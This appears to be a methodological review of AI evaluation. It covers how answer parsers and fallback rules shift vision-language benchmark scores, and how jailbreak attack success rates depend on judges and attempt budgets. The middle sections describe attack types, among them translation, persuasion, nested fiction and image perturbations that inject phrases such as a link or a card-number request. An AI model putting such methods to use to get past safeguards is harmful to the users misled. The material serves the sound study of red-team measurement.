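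PMC-VQA's scorer compares every reply with the option texts, even when its parser has already found a letter. For 153 of 600 items, the parser had read Llama's answer correctly, but the comparison replaced it with a different option. The comparison also turned some wrong answers into correct ones, so the net loss was 21.0 points. The fallback for unreadable replies added 2.0 points, which left Llama 19.0 points below its score from the parser alone. Pixtral gained 7.5 points from the same code because it gave far more unreadable replies and few readable ones that the scorer could replace.

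A parser can also pick up a letter that was not meant as an answer. InfoChartQA's *compare_multiple.py*, which scores questions about infographics, adds a space at each end of the reply and, if it finds no letter in brackets, looks for a capital letter between two spaces. In the road-sign example, a model might reply "A triangular give way sign." The code would extract the "A" at the start as option A, the stop sign, although the model named option B. The non-compliance rate would not count this reply, because the parser found a letter.

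When a model reasons before answering, its reply contains more option letters, so a parser can more easily pick the wrong one. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking always gave a readable answer on MMAD, so its non-compliance rate was zero, but its reasoning often repeated the list of options. Of MMAD's thirteen evaluation scripts, eleven keep the last letter they find and two keep the first. The last letter matched the model's stated answer in all 1,666 replies that finished their reasoning, and gave an accuracy of 78.4%. The first letter disagreed with the stated answer in 15.9% of cases and gave an accuracy of 68.9%, 9.5 points lower.

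Developers also change parsers without announcing it. MMMU's scorer searches the whole reply, while the scorer for its successor, MMMU-Pro, searches only the text after the last "Answer:". According to Hasan and Lwowski, neither benchmark's paper mentions the change.

### Comparing the rules with human readers

Someone has to read the replies to find out which rule most closely matches the models' answers. Hasan and Lwowski drew 130 MMAD replies from Pixtral and Llama, including 110 that the parser could not parse. Two readers, one an author and the other unaware of the hypothesis, saw the question, the options and the full reply, but not the correct answer or any rule's result. They recorded which option the model had chosen, or noted that it had chosen none or contradicted itself. They agreed on 38 of the 40 replies that both read.

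The models committed to an option in only 23% of the 110 unreadable replies. The closest-option rule scored 72% of the 110 as correct, so in most of the replies it marked correct, the model had not committed to any option. Abstention made the opposite error by marking as wrong the 17% of replies in which the model stated the correct answer in words, such as "No."

The closest-option rule produces the larger error. If the 17% applied to all unreadable replies on MMAD, abstention would understate accuracy by about 5 points for Pixtral and 6 for Llama, while the closest-option rule would overstate it by about 16 points for both. These estimates are rough because Llama apparently answered in words more often than Pixtral.

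On PMC-VQA, the closest-option rule understates Llama's accuracy instead of overstating it. Among 48 of Llama's replies, the rule marked 15 correct answers wrong and 4 wrong answers correct. For Pixtral, the figures were 2 and 5. Subtracting a fixed number of points from closest-option scores would therefore make some of them less accurate.

Likelihood scoring avoids parsing, but it measures the model's preference for certain letters as well as its knowledge. On OmniMedVQA, Llama gave "A" the highest probability on 459 of 600 items, although "A" was correct only 29% of the time. Its accuracy was 40.3% with likelihood scoring and 56.5% with the closest-option rule.

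The paper concludes that no standard rule reliably recovers what the model answered. This is true of the simple rules in the scoring code, but a language model that read the whole reply did much better. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same instructions as the human readers, agreed with the human label on 127 of the 130 MMAD replies. MathVista's pipeline already includes a similar step. The closest-option rule added about 10 points without that step and only 0.9 with it.

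Even perfect parsing doesn't settle how to score a reply that contains no answer. For someone who wants to install the model on a production line, "The object is a nail" is a failure, and the abstention rule correctly marks it wrong. For someone who wants to know whether the model can see the defect, the reply is closer to missing data, and they would learn more from a better prompt than from any scoring rule.

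The human labels are strongest for yes/no questions, where readers can most easily tell whether a model has answered. The evidence on PMC-VQA is more limited, with 60 items in the human check. All five models were small and ran in 4-bit form, which could have made them worse at following instructions, although the researchers report that 8-bit versions did not fix the problem. They found no reliable change in the models' ranking when they changed only the fallback. Abstention put a different model first on MMMU, but the difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.58$).

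*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) examined answer extraction in text-only models. According to Hasan and Lwowski, it kept the extractor fixed and changed the prompt format, so it does not show how much the fallback alone contributes.

### How common harnesses extract answers

A shared harness makes scores easier to compare but doesn't guarantee a single scoring rule. VLMEvalKit supports more than 200 models and 80 benchmarks and supplies the scores for a public leaderboard. Duan, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *VLMEvalKit*, describe a two-stage method for scoring multiple-choice questions. The code first looks for an option's letter or text in the reply. If that fails, a language model picks the option closest in meaning.

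This should work well for "No." or "The answer is (B)." For the nail reply, the result depends on whether the language model is allowed to say that no option fits.

According to VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart*, the second stage runs only if the user has provided an API key for a language model. Without a key, the harness only searches for "Yes", "No" or a letter. Two people can therefore run the same command on the same model and score it by different rules. Users can also run a small extraction model on their own machine, but the *Quickstart* warns that evaluation may fail if that model follows instructions poorly.

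Hasan and Lwowski found in VLMEvalKit's code that it picks a random option when the language model repeatedly fails to extract an answer. When run without a language model, it records a fixed placeholder. Individual benchmarks can have their own rules. VLMEvalKit's *cmmmu.py*, which scores a Chinese counterpart of MMMU, also guesses at random. The next line would return an empty answer, but a developer has disabled it.

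VLMEvalKit has an optional mode that rarely gives credit for lucky guesses. It asks each question as many times as there are options, rotating the options one place each time, and gives credit only if the model is right every time. With four options, random guesses succeed on all four versions about once in 256 attempts. The mode is also a harder test, because one wrong answer fails the whole question, so its scores are not comparable with ordinary accuracy.

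Parsing rules also change over time. OpenCompass' own project description, *A Toolkit for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models*, lists an August 2025 revision that sends more replies to the language model and slightly raises multiple-choice scores. A month later, the developers added an option that separates a model's reasoning from its answer. They strongly recommend it for reasoning models, but users have to turn it on.

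The same update also lets users choose a different file format for saved replies. VLMEvalKit had been saving them in spreadsheets, where a cell holds at most 32,767 characters. Longer replies were cut off at the end, where a reasoning model usually gives its answer. Anyone re-scoring old files should first check for truncated replies, because a parser can't recover the missing text.

LMMs-Eval, the harness by Zhang and colleagues, leaves answer extraction largely to the code for each benchmark. FlagEvalMM, another open-source harness, adapts MMMU's official scorer "to improve robustness", and for some mathematics questions it uses a language model to extract the answer before scoring. EvalScope can run either its own code or VLMEvalKit's. Its documentation warns that the two extract answers differently and advises against mixing them within a comparison.

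Developers who test their own models have even more freedom. MMMU's official instructions let them submit full replies for the benchmark's parser, or extract the answers themselves and submit only the final letters. Either way, the result is an MMMU score, and readers can't tell which parser was used unless the developer says so.

### A developer's own comparison

Mistral AI published an early measurement of parser effects with one of its own models. Agrawal, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Pixtral 12B*, saved the replies of four open models and scored them under four increasingly tolerant rules. These are the results on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, with 6 as an example of a correct answer:

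| What the scorer accepts | Llama-3.2 11B | Llama-3.2 90B | Qwen2-VL 7B | Pixtral 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only "Final Answer: 6" | 14.8% | 33.8% | 41.2% | 81.8% |
| Also "Answer: 6" | 20.4% | 33.9% | 73.8% | 81.9% |
| Also answers with bold or italic markup | 29.9% | 35.6% | 73.8% | 81.9% |
| The correct answer anywhere in the reply | 78.5% | 79.1% | 77.5% | 82.0% |

Pixtral comes first in every row, but its lead over Llama-3.2 90B falls from 48.0 points to 2.9. Qwen2-VL 7B drops from second place under the strictest rule to last under the most tolerant one. Changing the parser can clearly affect a ranking, unlike the fallback in Hasan and Lwowski's experiment.

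The last row is an upper bound because its rule would accept "6000" when the answer is 6. For the two Llama models, most of the gain appears only in that row, so part of it may come from wrong answers marked correct. Across the same four rules on MMMU, Llama-3.2 11B's score rose from 23.0% to 45.3%, while Pixtral's stayed at 52.0%.

Strict parsing made Mistral's own model look better, so the researchers deserve credit for publishing the tolerant scores and releasing their code. They also adapted the prompt and parser to each model to try to recover the scores that other developers had reported. With these changes, Qwen2-VL 7B reached 83.4% on ChartQA, slightly above Pixtral's 81.8%. Pixtral wasn't tuned this way, and the prompts differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the parser's effect.

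The Mistral results seem to contradict those of Hasan and Lwowski, who found that Pixtral was one of the two models that rambled on MMAD. The prompts may explain the difference. Mistral's ChartQA prompt describes the answer format in detail, lets the model reason first and repeats the format instructions at the end, while MMAD's prompt has a single sentence about the format. The questions, the length limit and the use of 4-bit weights also differed, so the cause is uncertain. A non-compliance rate describes a model under a particular prompt, so a low rate on one benchmark does not guarantee a low rate on another.

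### Do stronger models make the problem disappear?

The choice of parser may still matter as models get better at following instructions, because a model's answers can be easy to parse on one benchmark and hard to parse on another. The MMAD results give some reason to expect it to matter less, since three of the five models never triggered the fallback. But one of those three, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave no readable answer to 17% of the MMMU questions and 61% of the MathVision ones. Larger models are not reliably easier to parse either. Llama-3.2 90B was much easier to parse than the 11B version on MMMU, where tolerant scoring added only 3.0 points, but on ChartQA tolerant scoring added 45.3 points.

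The leading proprietary models of 2024 also scored lower when the prompt did not specify an answer format. On VQAv2, a benchmark of short questions about photographs, Agrawal and colleagues compared a vague prompt with one that explained how to write the answer. The explicit prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 50.2% to 70.7% and GPT-4o from 64.2% to 77.8%, while Pixtral stayed at about 79%. The researchers attribute such gains to correct replies that the scorer had rejected for their form. A reader who saw only the vague-prompt scores would have concluded that Pixtral, a 12-billion-parameter model, was far better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at interpreting photographs.

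Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking is the strongest counterexample, because it followed the format perfectly and its score still changed by 9.5 points between parsers. Better instruction-following prevents missing answers, but longer reasoning gives a parser more places to pick the wrong letter. Removing the reasoning before scoring would probably prevent most of these errors, and an evaluator can check this by scoring the saved replies with and without it.

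Hasan and Lwowski tested no proprietary models and none above 12 billion parameters, so it is still unclear whether today's largest models have the same weakness. Researchers could extend the test without running any new models by re-scoring saved answers under several rules. AIMS's *MMMU_DEV_VAL* lists 1,050 MMMU items with saved answers from OpenVLMRecords, a public collection.

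## Attack success under different judges and attempt budgets

Harmful requests have no answer key, so an attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the judge and the attempt budget. In one text-only experiment, the same attack had an ASR of 96.0% with a judge that looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% with a judge that applied a scoring rubric.

### What the rate estimates

Let $R_{it}$ be the response to request $P_i$ on attempt $t$. With an attempt budget of $K$, the usual definition is

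$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{t \le K} J(R_{it}; P_i)$$

The attack success rate over $K$ attempts is the share of requests for which at least one of the $K$ responses passes the judge. It can reach 100% even if the model refuses 98 times out of 100.

Evaluators also combine attempts in other ways. Some have a scoring model pick the most harmful-looking response and send only that one to the judge. Others let an attack revise its prompt hundreds of times but judge only the response to the final version. Evaluators can also average over all responses, which gives a rate that, unlike the definition above, doesn't grow with the budget.

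The choice of requests also matters, because a high ASR on requests that are not clearly harmful is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of attacks on text models. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of them succeeded without any attack. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two.

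Finally, the rate for a bare model measures only its own refusals, while the rate for a product also reflects whatever its filters catch.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and all $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

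If $p$ is 1%, the reported rate is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and 98% for 400, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

The formula fails to predict the ASR for many attempts from the one-attempt ASR when some requests are easier than others. The table compares two imaginary models, both with a one-attempt ASR of 2%.

| Attempts | Every request has $p$ = 2% | A fifth have $p$ = 10%, the rest 0 |
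|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 13.0% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 19.9% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 20.0% |

The attack success rate for the model in the last column can never exceed 20%, because further attempts only produce more successes on requests that have already succeeded. For a given average success rate per attempt, the many-attempt rate is highest when all requests are equally difficult, so putting the average into the formula gives an upper limit. Evaluators need several responses per request to find the actual rate.

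Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect in two text-only Llama 2 models. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 decoding configurations. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-attempt average, but they raised the 49-attempt rate because even a small chance per attempt can produce a success over 49 attempts.

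The formula applies to an attacker who resends the same prompt and samples a new response each time. Under greedy decoding the responses are nearly identical, so 90 attempts are only slightly more likely to succeed than one. An attack that revises its prompt after every refusal doesn't fit the formula either, because $p$ changes with each revision.

A filter can lower $p$ considerably. If it blocks a random 95% of harmful answers, a $p$ of 1% becomes 0.05%, and the chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds falls from 60% to 4.4%. The benefit is smaller if the filter consistently misses the same requests. A product may also suspend users who keep trying, which limits $K$.

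### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison of two attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that comparing the quantities behind the rates be relevant to the claim. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate measure its quantity accurately.

They give a published comparison on Llama 2 13B as an example of incoherence. An attack that varies the decoding settings scored 89%, and one that adds an optimized string of characters to the prompt scored 31%. But the decoding attack sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked one for the judge, while the string attack had one response per request. With 392 attempts, even a per-attempt success probability $p$ of 1% gives a success rate of 98%, so the gap is not evidence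 that changing the decoding settings is the better attack.

A coherent comparison would give both attacks 392 attempts. For the string attack, the researchers suggest testing 392 of the strings it produces over its 500 optimization steps and counting a success if any of them works. The judge would still have to be about equally accurate on both sets of responses.

An attack that gets many attempts should be compared with a baseline that also gets many. The large comparison reported a best result of 88% on Llama 2 7B, using about 50 attempts per request, while most other attacks scored below 60%. Its baseline was a single unmodified request, which succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times at temperature 2.0, the success rate was 83%. The exact figure is uncertain because they used a slightly different judge, and such a high temperature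 can produce incoherent text that a judge may mislabel. But much of the apparent advantage of the more elaborate attacks could come from having more attempts than the baseline.

### How judge errors change the rate

Let $\alpha$ be the true share of successful attacks. If the judge detects a share $d$ of real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, the expected one-attempt rate is

$$\text{measured ASR} = d\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

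Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%. This happens if, for example, the judge detects 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on one system, but detects 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the other. An evaluator who knows these error rates can correct for them:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured ASR} - f}{d - f}$$

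This gives 50% for both systems. The correction requires separate error rates for each model and attack, which the researchers say evaluators rarely report.

The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which Claude Haiku had a lower ASR than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge (24% versus 40%) but a higher one under a judge based on ChatGPT (64% versus 36%).

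False alarms accumulate over attempts just as real successes do. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a judge with a 1% false alarm rate would count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts, even if every response was harmless. Keeping that figure below 5% would take a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. These calculations assume independent errors. A judge that makes the same mistake on similar responses would accumulate false successes more slowly, but its accuracy on single responses still isn't enough to validate a success rate measured over many attempts.

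### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a text-only experiment with eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They tested each attack on the same 50 AdvBench requests per model, for a total of 150 request-model pairs per attack, and used three judges.

The keyword judge counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The classifier, a small model trained on human preferences between responses, gives each response a risk score and counts scores above 0.5. The rubric judge is Qwen3-30B with the instructions from an existing benchmark called StrongREJECT. It decides whether the response is a refusal ($r$ = 1 if so, 0 otherwise) and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The published score is

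$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

and a success needs a score above 0.5. A response with 3 for both ratings scores exactly 0.5 and fails, while one with a 3 and a 4 passes.

The table gives average rates over the three models for five of the attacks and for the unmodified requests.

| Type of attack | Responses per request | Keyword judge | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
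| Refinement of the prompt by another model | up to 9 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | up to 25 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fictional story | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first among the eight attacks under the keyword judge and the classifier, but last under the rubric judge, where it does worse than no attack. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna responses that a scoring model had selected and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so the keyword judge counts it as a success. The rubric judge treats a response with no specific help as a refusal. Both judges count a request as a success if any of its responses passes, so the rule for combining attempts does not explain the gap between them.

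Which judge is more lenient depends on the attack. For the fictional story, the classifier found no successes, while the rubric judge found 56 out of 150. For translation, the classifier found many more than the rubric judge. Even the keyword judge isn't always the most lenient. On Vicuna, it put persuasion's success rate at 92%, while the rubric judge put it at 100%. The keyword judge can count a response as a refusal because it includes a phrase such as "I cannot", even if the response provides what the user wanted, whereas the rubric judge is instructed to ignore most disclaimers.

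The judges disagree, but the experiment has no human labels for individual responses, so it can't show how often each judge is wrong. The back-translations are good evidence against the keyword judge. The rubric judge rates whether a response is specific and convincing, not whether it is correct, so confident but useless instructions could pass. Its model, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided the refinement attack, and persuasion came first only with this judge. That could be bias towards the model's own prompts, or persuasion could simply work well. Nguyen and colleagues note that they still need to verify the code that rescales the ratings and selects responses.

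### Changing the budget

In a follow-up on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues changed the budgets of two attacks and scored both with the rubric judge.

| Attack | Original budget | ASR | New budget | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fictional story | 1 response | 32% | 5 responses | 66% |
| Rewriting | 5 searches of up to 5 rounds | 64% | 1 search of up to 5 rounds | 16% |

Rewriting led by 32 points under the original attempt budgets and trailed by 50 points under the new ones, so a researcher who published only one comparison could have named either attack as the stronger one.

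If every request had a 32% chance of success per attempt, the formula for repeated attempts gives 85% after five attempts at the fictional story. The observed 66% is lower, as expected when some requests are harder than others. For rewriting, five independent searches with a 16% success rate each would reach 58%, close to the observed 64%. The number of chances could therefore explain most of the reversal.

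The experiment can't confirm this, because the change to rewriting reduced both the number of responses and the number of starting points. The researchers ran the experiment only once and did no significance tests. With 50 requests, gaps of 32 and 50 points are too large to come from the choice of requests alone, but the variation between complete runs is unknown.

The researchers also sent Llama 2-7B each of the 50 requests 100 times with no attack, at temperature 0.8, the default in the software that ran the model. In the main experiment, where each unmodified request got one response, the model's attack success rate was 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% under the keyword judge, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric judge. The researchers also read the responses themselves and informally estimated a rate of about 42%, without written criteria.

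A single-attempt rate of zero is compatible with these results. If every request had the same $p$, a rate of 50% after 100 attempts would imply a $p$ of about 0.7%. Fifty requests with one response each would then produce no successes 71% of the time.

But a small error rate in the judge could also produce the 50%. If the rubric judge scored all 100 responses to each request, a false alarm rate of 0.7% per response would yield 50% even if no response were harmful. It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the judge scored all 100 or only one selected response. The informal estimate of 42% makes it less likely that false alarms explain the whole result. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training makes harmful answers rare but does not eliminate them. The models are small and two of them are old, so the percentages probably don't apply to current products, but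 the same arithmetic does, including for requests with images.

### Disturbing an answer or controlling it

With images, attackers can pursue goals other than a harmful answer, so evaluators have more ways to define success. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tested an attack in which the user asks an innocent question about an image whose pixels the attacker has altered. The attacker may shift each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255, and wants the model's reply to contain a chosen phrase, such as "visit www.example.com".

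They used seven phrases, seven images and four small open vision-language models, and compared 6,615 pairs of replies to the clean and altered versions of an image. The same replies give very different rates under different definitions of success:

| What counts as a success | Pairs that qualify |
|---|---|
| The wording of the reply changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| A language model judged the change substantial or complete | 46.6% |
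| The reply contains anything related to the chosen phrase | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The reply contains the phrase or a close variant in meaning | 0.287% (19 pairs) |
| The reply contains the phrase almost word for word | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

In one of the two strictest cases, a model described a screenshot of Python code as a web browser and included the attacker's web address. In a weaker case, involving a scanned shipping bill and the phrase "tell me your card number", the model's reply mentioned an account number and a bank name, which would satisfy the middle definitions but not the strictest. In an attack about a rigged election, a model described a picture of a cat as a collage with the word "PRESIDENT", which counts only under the broadest definition of a delivered phrase.

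The right definition of success depends on the attacker's aim. For an attacker who wants users to click a link, the output must contain the exact address, so the relevant figure is 0.030%. Stopping a model from describing images properly requires only a substantial change in the output, which the attack achieved on almost half of the pairs.

The 66.4% is also an average over very different models. The wording changed in 98.6% to 100% of pairs for three of them, but never for BLIP-2, which supplied a third of all pairs. Without BLIP-2, the rate would be over 99%.

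Liu and Lao argue that published success rates of 60% to 80% for attacks with altered images mix up disturbance and delivery. Their results show how large the difference between the two can be but don't refute those rates. Some of the earlier work measured whether models complied with harmful requests, while *VisInject* tests only innocent questions. *VisInject* also combines two existing attacks, and its low delivery rate may be partly due to the step that transfers the signal to an ordinary photograph, which seems to lose the exact words.

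The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was checked against a "human labeller" that was actually another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.64 for disturbance and 0.77 for delivery. The two models could share the same errors, so this agreement is weaker validation than the term "human labeller" suggests. Shared errors matter less for the strictest definition, because anyone can search the replies for the exact phrase.

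### Human ratings of harm

Human judges avoid some of these problems, but the evaluator still has to decide how much harm counts as a success. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, had 26 specialists write 726 adversarial prompts, half with an image and half in matching text-only versions. They sent each prompt once to eight commercial models through the developers' services, in two phases. The results therefore apply to the models together with any hidden filters, at an attempt budget of one.

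Raters scored each response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), giving 82,256 ratings in all. For seven of the eight models, the published ASR matches the share of ratings that were 2 or higher, so even "mildly harmful" ratings apparently count as successes. The ASRs also appear to be shares of ratings rather than of requests, which makes them hard to compare with the other rates in this section. The next table uses the published counts to recalculate the ASRs with a higher threshold.

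| Model | Rated 2 or more | Rated 3 or more | Rated 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 26.6% | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10.7% | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.1% | 8.2% | 4.4% |

Ford and colleagues conclude that GPT and Claude models became more vulnerable from one generation to the next. This holds for Claude at every threshold, but for GPT only if mild harm counts, because GPT-5 received fewer ratings of 3 or more than GPT-4o. The Pixtral and Qwen models improved at every threshold.

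The increase in mild ratings for GPT-5 may come partly from a change in how it refuses requests. Flat refusals account for 62.8% of GPT-4o's ratings but only 0.4% of GPT-5's. A careful answer to a harmful request contains material that raters can mark as mildly harmful, which a flat refusal does not. The two phases also used different groups of raters, 17 in the first and 12 in the second, so stricter raters could account for some of the change. The researchers' statistical model adjusts for differences between individual raters, but the raw ASRs do not.

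Most disagreements between raters were between 1 and 2, which is where the threshold of 2 falls. Exact agreement ranged from 46% for Pixtral 12B to 79% for GPT-4o. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.28 for GPT-5 to 0.94 for GPT-4o. For some models, alpha is low partly because raters rarely chose anything above 1, and alpha gives little credit for agreement on such a common rating. GPT-5 scored 0.93 on another measure that allows for this. Still, a threshold of 3 would probably give a more reliable ASR than a threshold of 2.

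The study also cautions against applying text-only rates to requests with images. In the full results in its appendix, which differ from some figures in the main text, GPT-4o's ASR was 30% for text-only prompts and 9% for matching prompts with images. GPT-5's rates were 26% and 27%, respectively.

### Judges that respond to presentation

A judge should give the same verdict when only the presentation of a response changes. Nguyen and colleagues had three text models rate the quality of answers from 1 to 10. Rewriting the answers in a fearful tone, which was meant to leave the information intact, lowered the average rating by 0.4 points for Llama 2, 0.9 for Vicuna and 1.9 for Qwen3-8B. These models were small and rated general quality, so the results don't show how much tone affects a verdict on harm.

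Vision-language judges have to interpret images as well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, tested them on short episodes from a simple grid game, where software knows for certain whether the player completed the task. Each judge received the episode either as one composite picture or as separate images. This table gives the share of successful episodes that the judge accepted as successful:

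| Judge | One composite picture | Separate images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 67% |

GPT-4o's large change appears to rest on only about 18 successful episodes per judge, a number inferred from the percentages. The prompt wording and run conditions also differed between the two formats, and the average difference over ten judges was not statistically significant. In separate tests that changed the order, style or noise of the images, none of 180 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence for a general effect of presentation is therefore weak, though individual judges may be sensitive to it.

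A judge can be consistent and still be unreliable. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts in both formats because it rejected almost everything, including episodes that had succeeded. A harmfulness judge that always answered "safe" would be just as consistent and would report an ASR of zero for every model. Evaluators should test a judge on matched pairs of responses, one harmful and one harmless, and count how often it gets both right.

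In the grid game, GPT-5.4 got both episodes of a matched pair right 46.9% of the time from images and 76.5% of the time from an exact description of the game's state, so much of its difficulty was apparently in reading the images. The game did not involve harmful content, but a judge of the phishing request could similarly misread the screenshot of the bank's login page. An evaluator could check for this by replacing the screenshot with an accurate written description and seeing whether the verdicts change.

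## Comparisons of whole harnesses, tools and reasoning settings

Two teams that publish scores for the same model usually differ in several settings. One may use a shorter prompt, a higher token limit and a stricter parser, and also let the model run code. Comparing their whole harnesses is realistic but can't show which setting caused a difference in scores. The effect of one setting can also depend on another. For example, if the prompt demands a single letter and the limit is eight tokens, allowing reasoning and raising the limit could together raise the score considerably, but neither change would help on its own.

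### Twenty-six configurations on text questions

Testing every combination of a few settings recovers some of the lost information. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) did this for 12 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using only text. Each model answered the same 3,679 four-option questions under 26 configurations, always with greedy decoding. Twenty-four of these combine six option orders with four prompt formats, such as lettered or numbered options. In these 24, the prompt lists the options and a parser reads the reply. The other two show the model only the question and select the option text with the highest average log-probability per token.

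The table covers the four models that ranked first at least once. The reference configuration has lettered options in their original order.

| Model | Reference score | Lowest score | Highest score | Times ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 88.0% | 30.6% | 88.6% | 16 |
| llama3.3-70b | 83.2% | 52.0% | 83.2% | 1 |
| qwen3-14b | 79.9% | 55.9% | 80.4% | 8 |
| mixtral-8x7b | 62.9% | 47.6% | 66.1% | 1 |

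Two of the four models that ranked first did so by margins small enough to be luck, since llama3.3-70b won its configuration by one question and mixtral-8x7b by three. Which of the other two won depended consistently on the option labels. gemma4-31b ranked first in all 12 configurations with plain or bracketed letters, and qwen3-14b ranked first in all six with numbered options, each time by at least 91 questions. Rosenthal and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to labels in vision-language models, which lost an average of 16 points when numbers replaced capital letters.

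To find the most influential setting, Parupudi varied one setting at a time, kept the others at their reference values, and counted the questions that a model answered correctly under every variant. Average accuracy in the reference configuration was 75%. Models answered 60% of all questions correctly under all six option orders, 40% under all four prompt formats, and 31% when answers were scored both by parsing and by likelihood. The paper concludes that the scoring method matters most.

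That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the likelihood configurations also remove the list of options, so they change the task as well as the scoring. A model can't sensibly answer "Which of the following is true?" without seeing the options. An experiment that listed the options and compared the likelihoods of their letters would separate the two changes. Second, the result depends on five models, the four Gemma models and qwen3-32b, for which only 15% to 21% of questions stayed correct. For the other seven, the averages are nearly equal, at 41% for scoring and 40% for prompt format.

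Whether likelihood scoring suits chat models is also disputable. It is the default in widely used evaluation code, but chat models are trained to write replies, and no user receives an answer chosen by comparing likelihoods. Parupudi accepts that some readers will reject these two configurations and find a smaller effect.

gemma4-31b's 31% almost certainly comes from likelihood scoring, under which it ranked ninth and tenth. Dropping those configurations would still leave a large effect. With numbered options in their original order, its score must lie between 41% and 60%, because 41% of questions stayed correct under all four formats and the runner-up in that configuration scored 60%. Some of this loss may be a matter of parsing, since the harness stopped replies after eight tokens and marked unreadable ones wrong.

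### A test that few answers can pass

Parupudi also claims that adjacent models on the leaderboard tie on the questions that are stable for both, and that their order therefore comes from unstable questions. A question is stable for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26, so a single differing result makes it unstable. gemma4-31b got only 3.7% of questions right under all 26 configurations, although it got 98% right under at least one.

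A single bad configuration is enough to produce such a low figure, because a model can't be right every time on more questions than it gets right in its worst configuration. Even without a bad one, the criterion is severe. If a model had a 95% chance of a correct answer under each configuration, independently of the others, it would be right all 26 times on only

$$0.95^{26} \approx 26\%$$

of questions. Real errors are not independent, so the true share would be higher, but most readers would still call a model with 95% accuracy everywhere reliable.

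The criterion also makes ties very likely. Two models can differ on a stable question only if one is right in all 26 configurations and the other is wrong in all 26, which rarely happens even when one model is clearly better. For example, mixtral-8x7b leads llama3.2-3b by 8.2 points in the reference configuration and never falls behind it in the other 25. Parupudi still counts this lead as a product of the harness, because the two models tie on the 230 questions that both answer stably.

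On average, switching from the reference configuration to one of the 26 others reverses the order of 29% of model pairs. For example, gemma4-12b leads qwen3-14b by 0.1 points in the reference configuration but trails it in 21 of the others, so their order is meaningless. gemma4-31b's lead over llama3.3-70b reverses in eight. These reversals support the paper's claim that a leaderboard with one configuration can rank the wrong model first, but not its much stronger claim that neighbouring models have no stable difference.

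### Two protocols for the same language component

Developers usually build a vision-language model by training a text model further on images. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, measured how this affects the model's handling of text. They extracted the language component from released vision-language models and compared it with a text-only reference model.

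The paper defines two standard protocols within one harness. The instruct protocol puts each question in the model's chat template and gives no worked examples. The community-default protocol omits the template and adds each benchmark's usual worked examples, five for MMLU and eight for the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. The paper calls disagreement between the protocols "diagnostic", but the size of that disagreement is unknown because the paper publishes no side-by-side scores and reports losses only from the instruct protocol.

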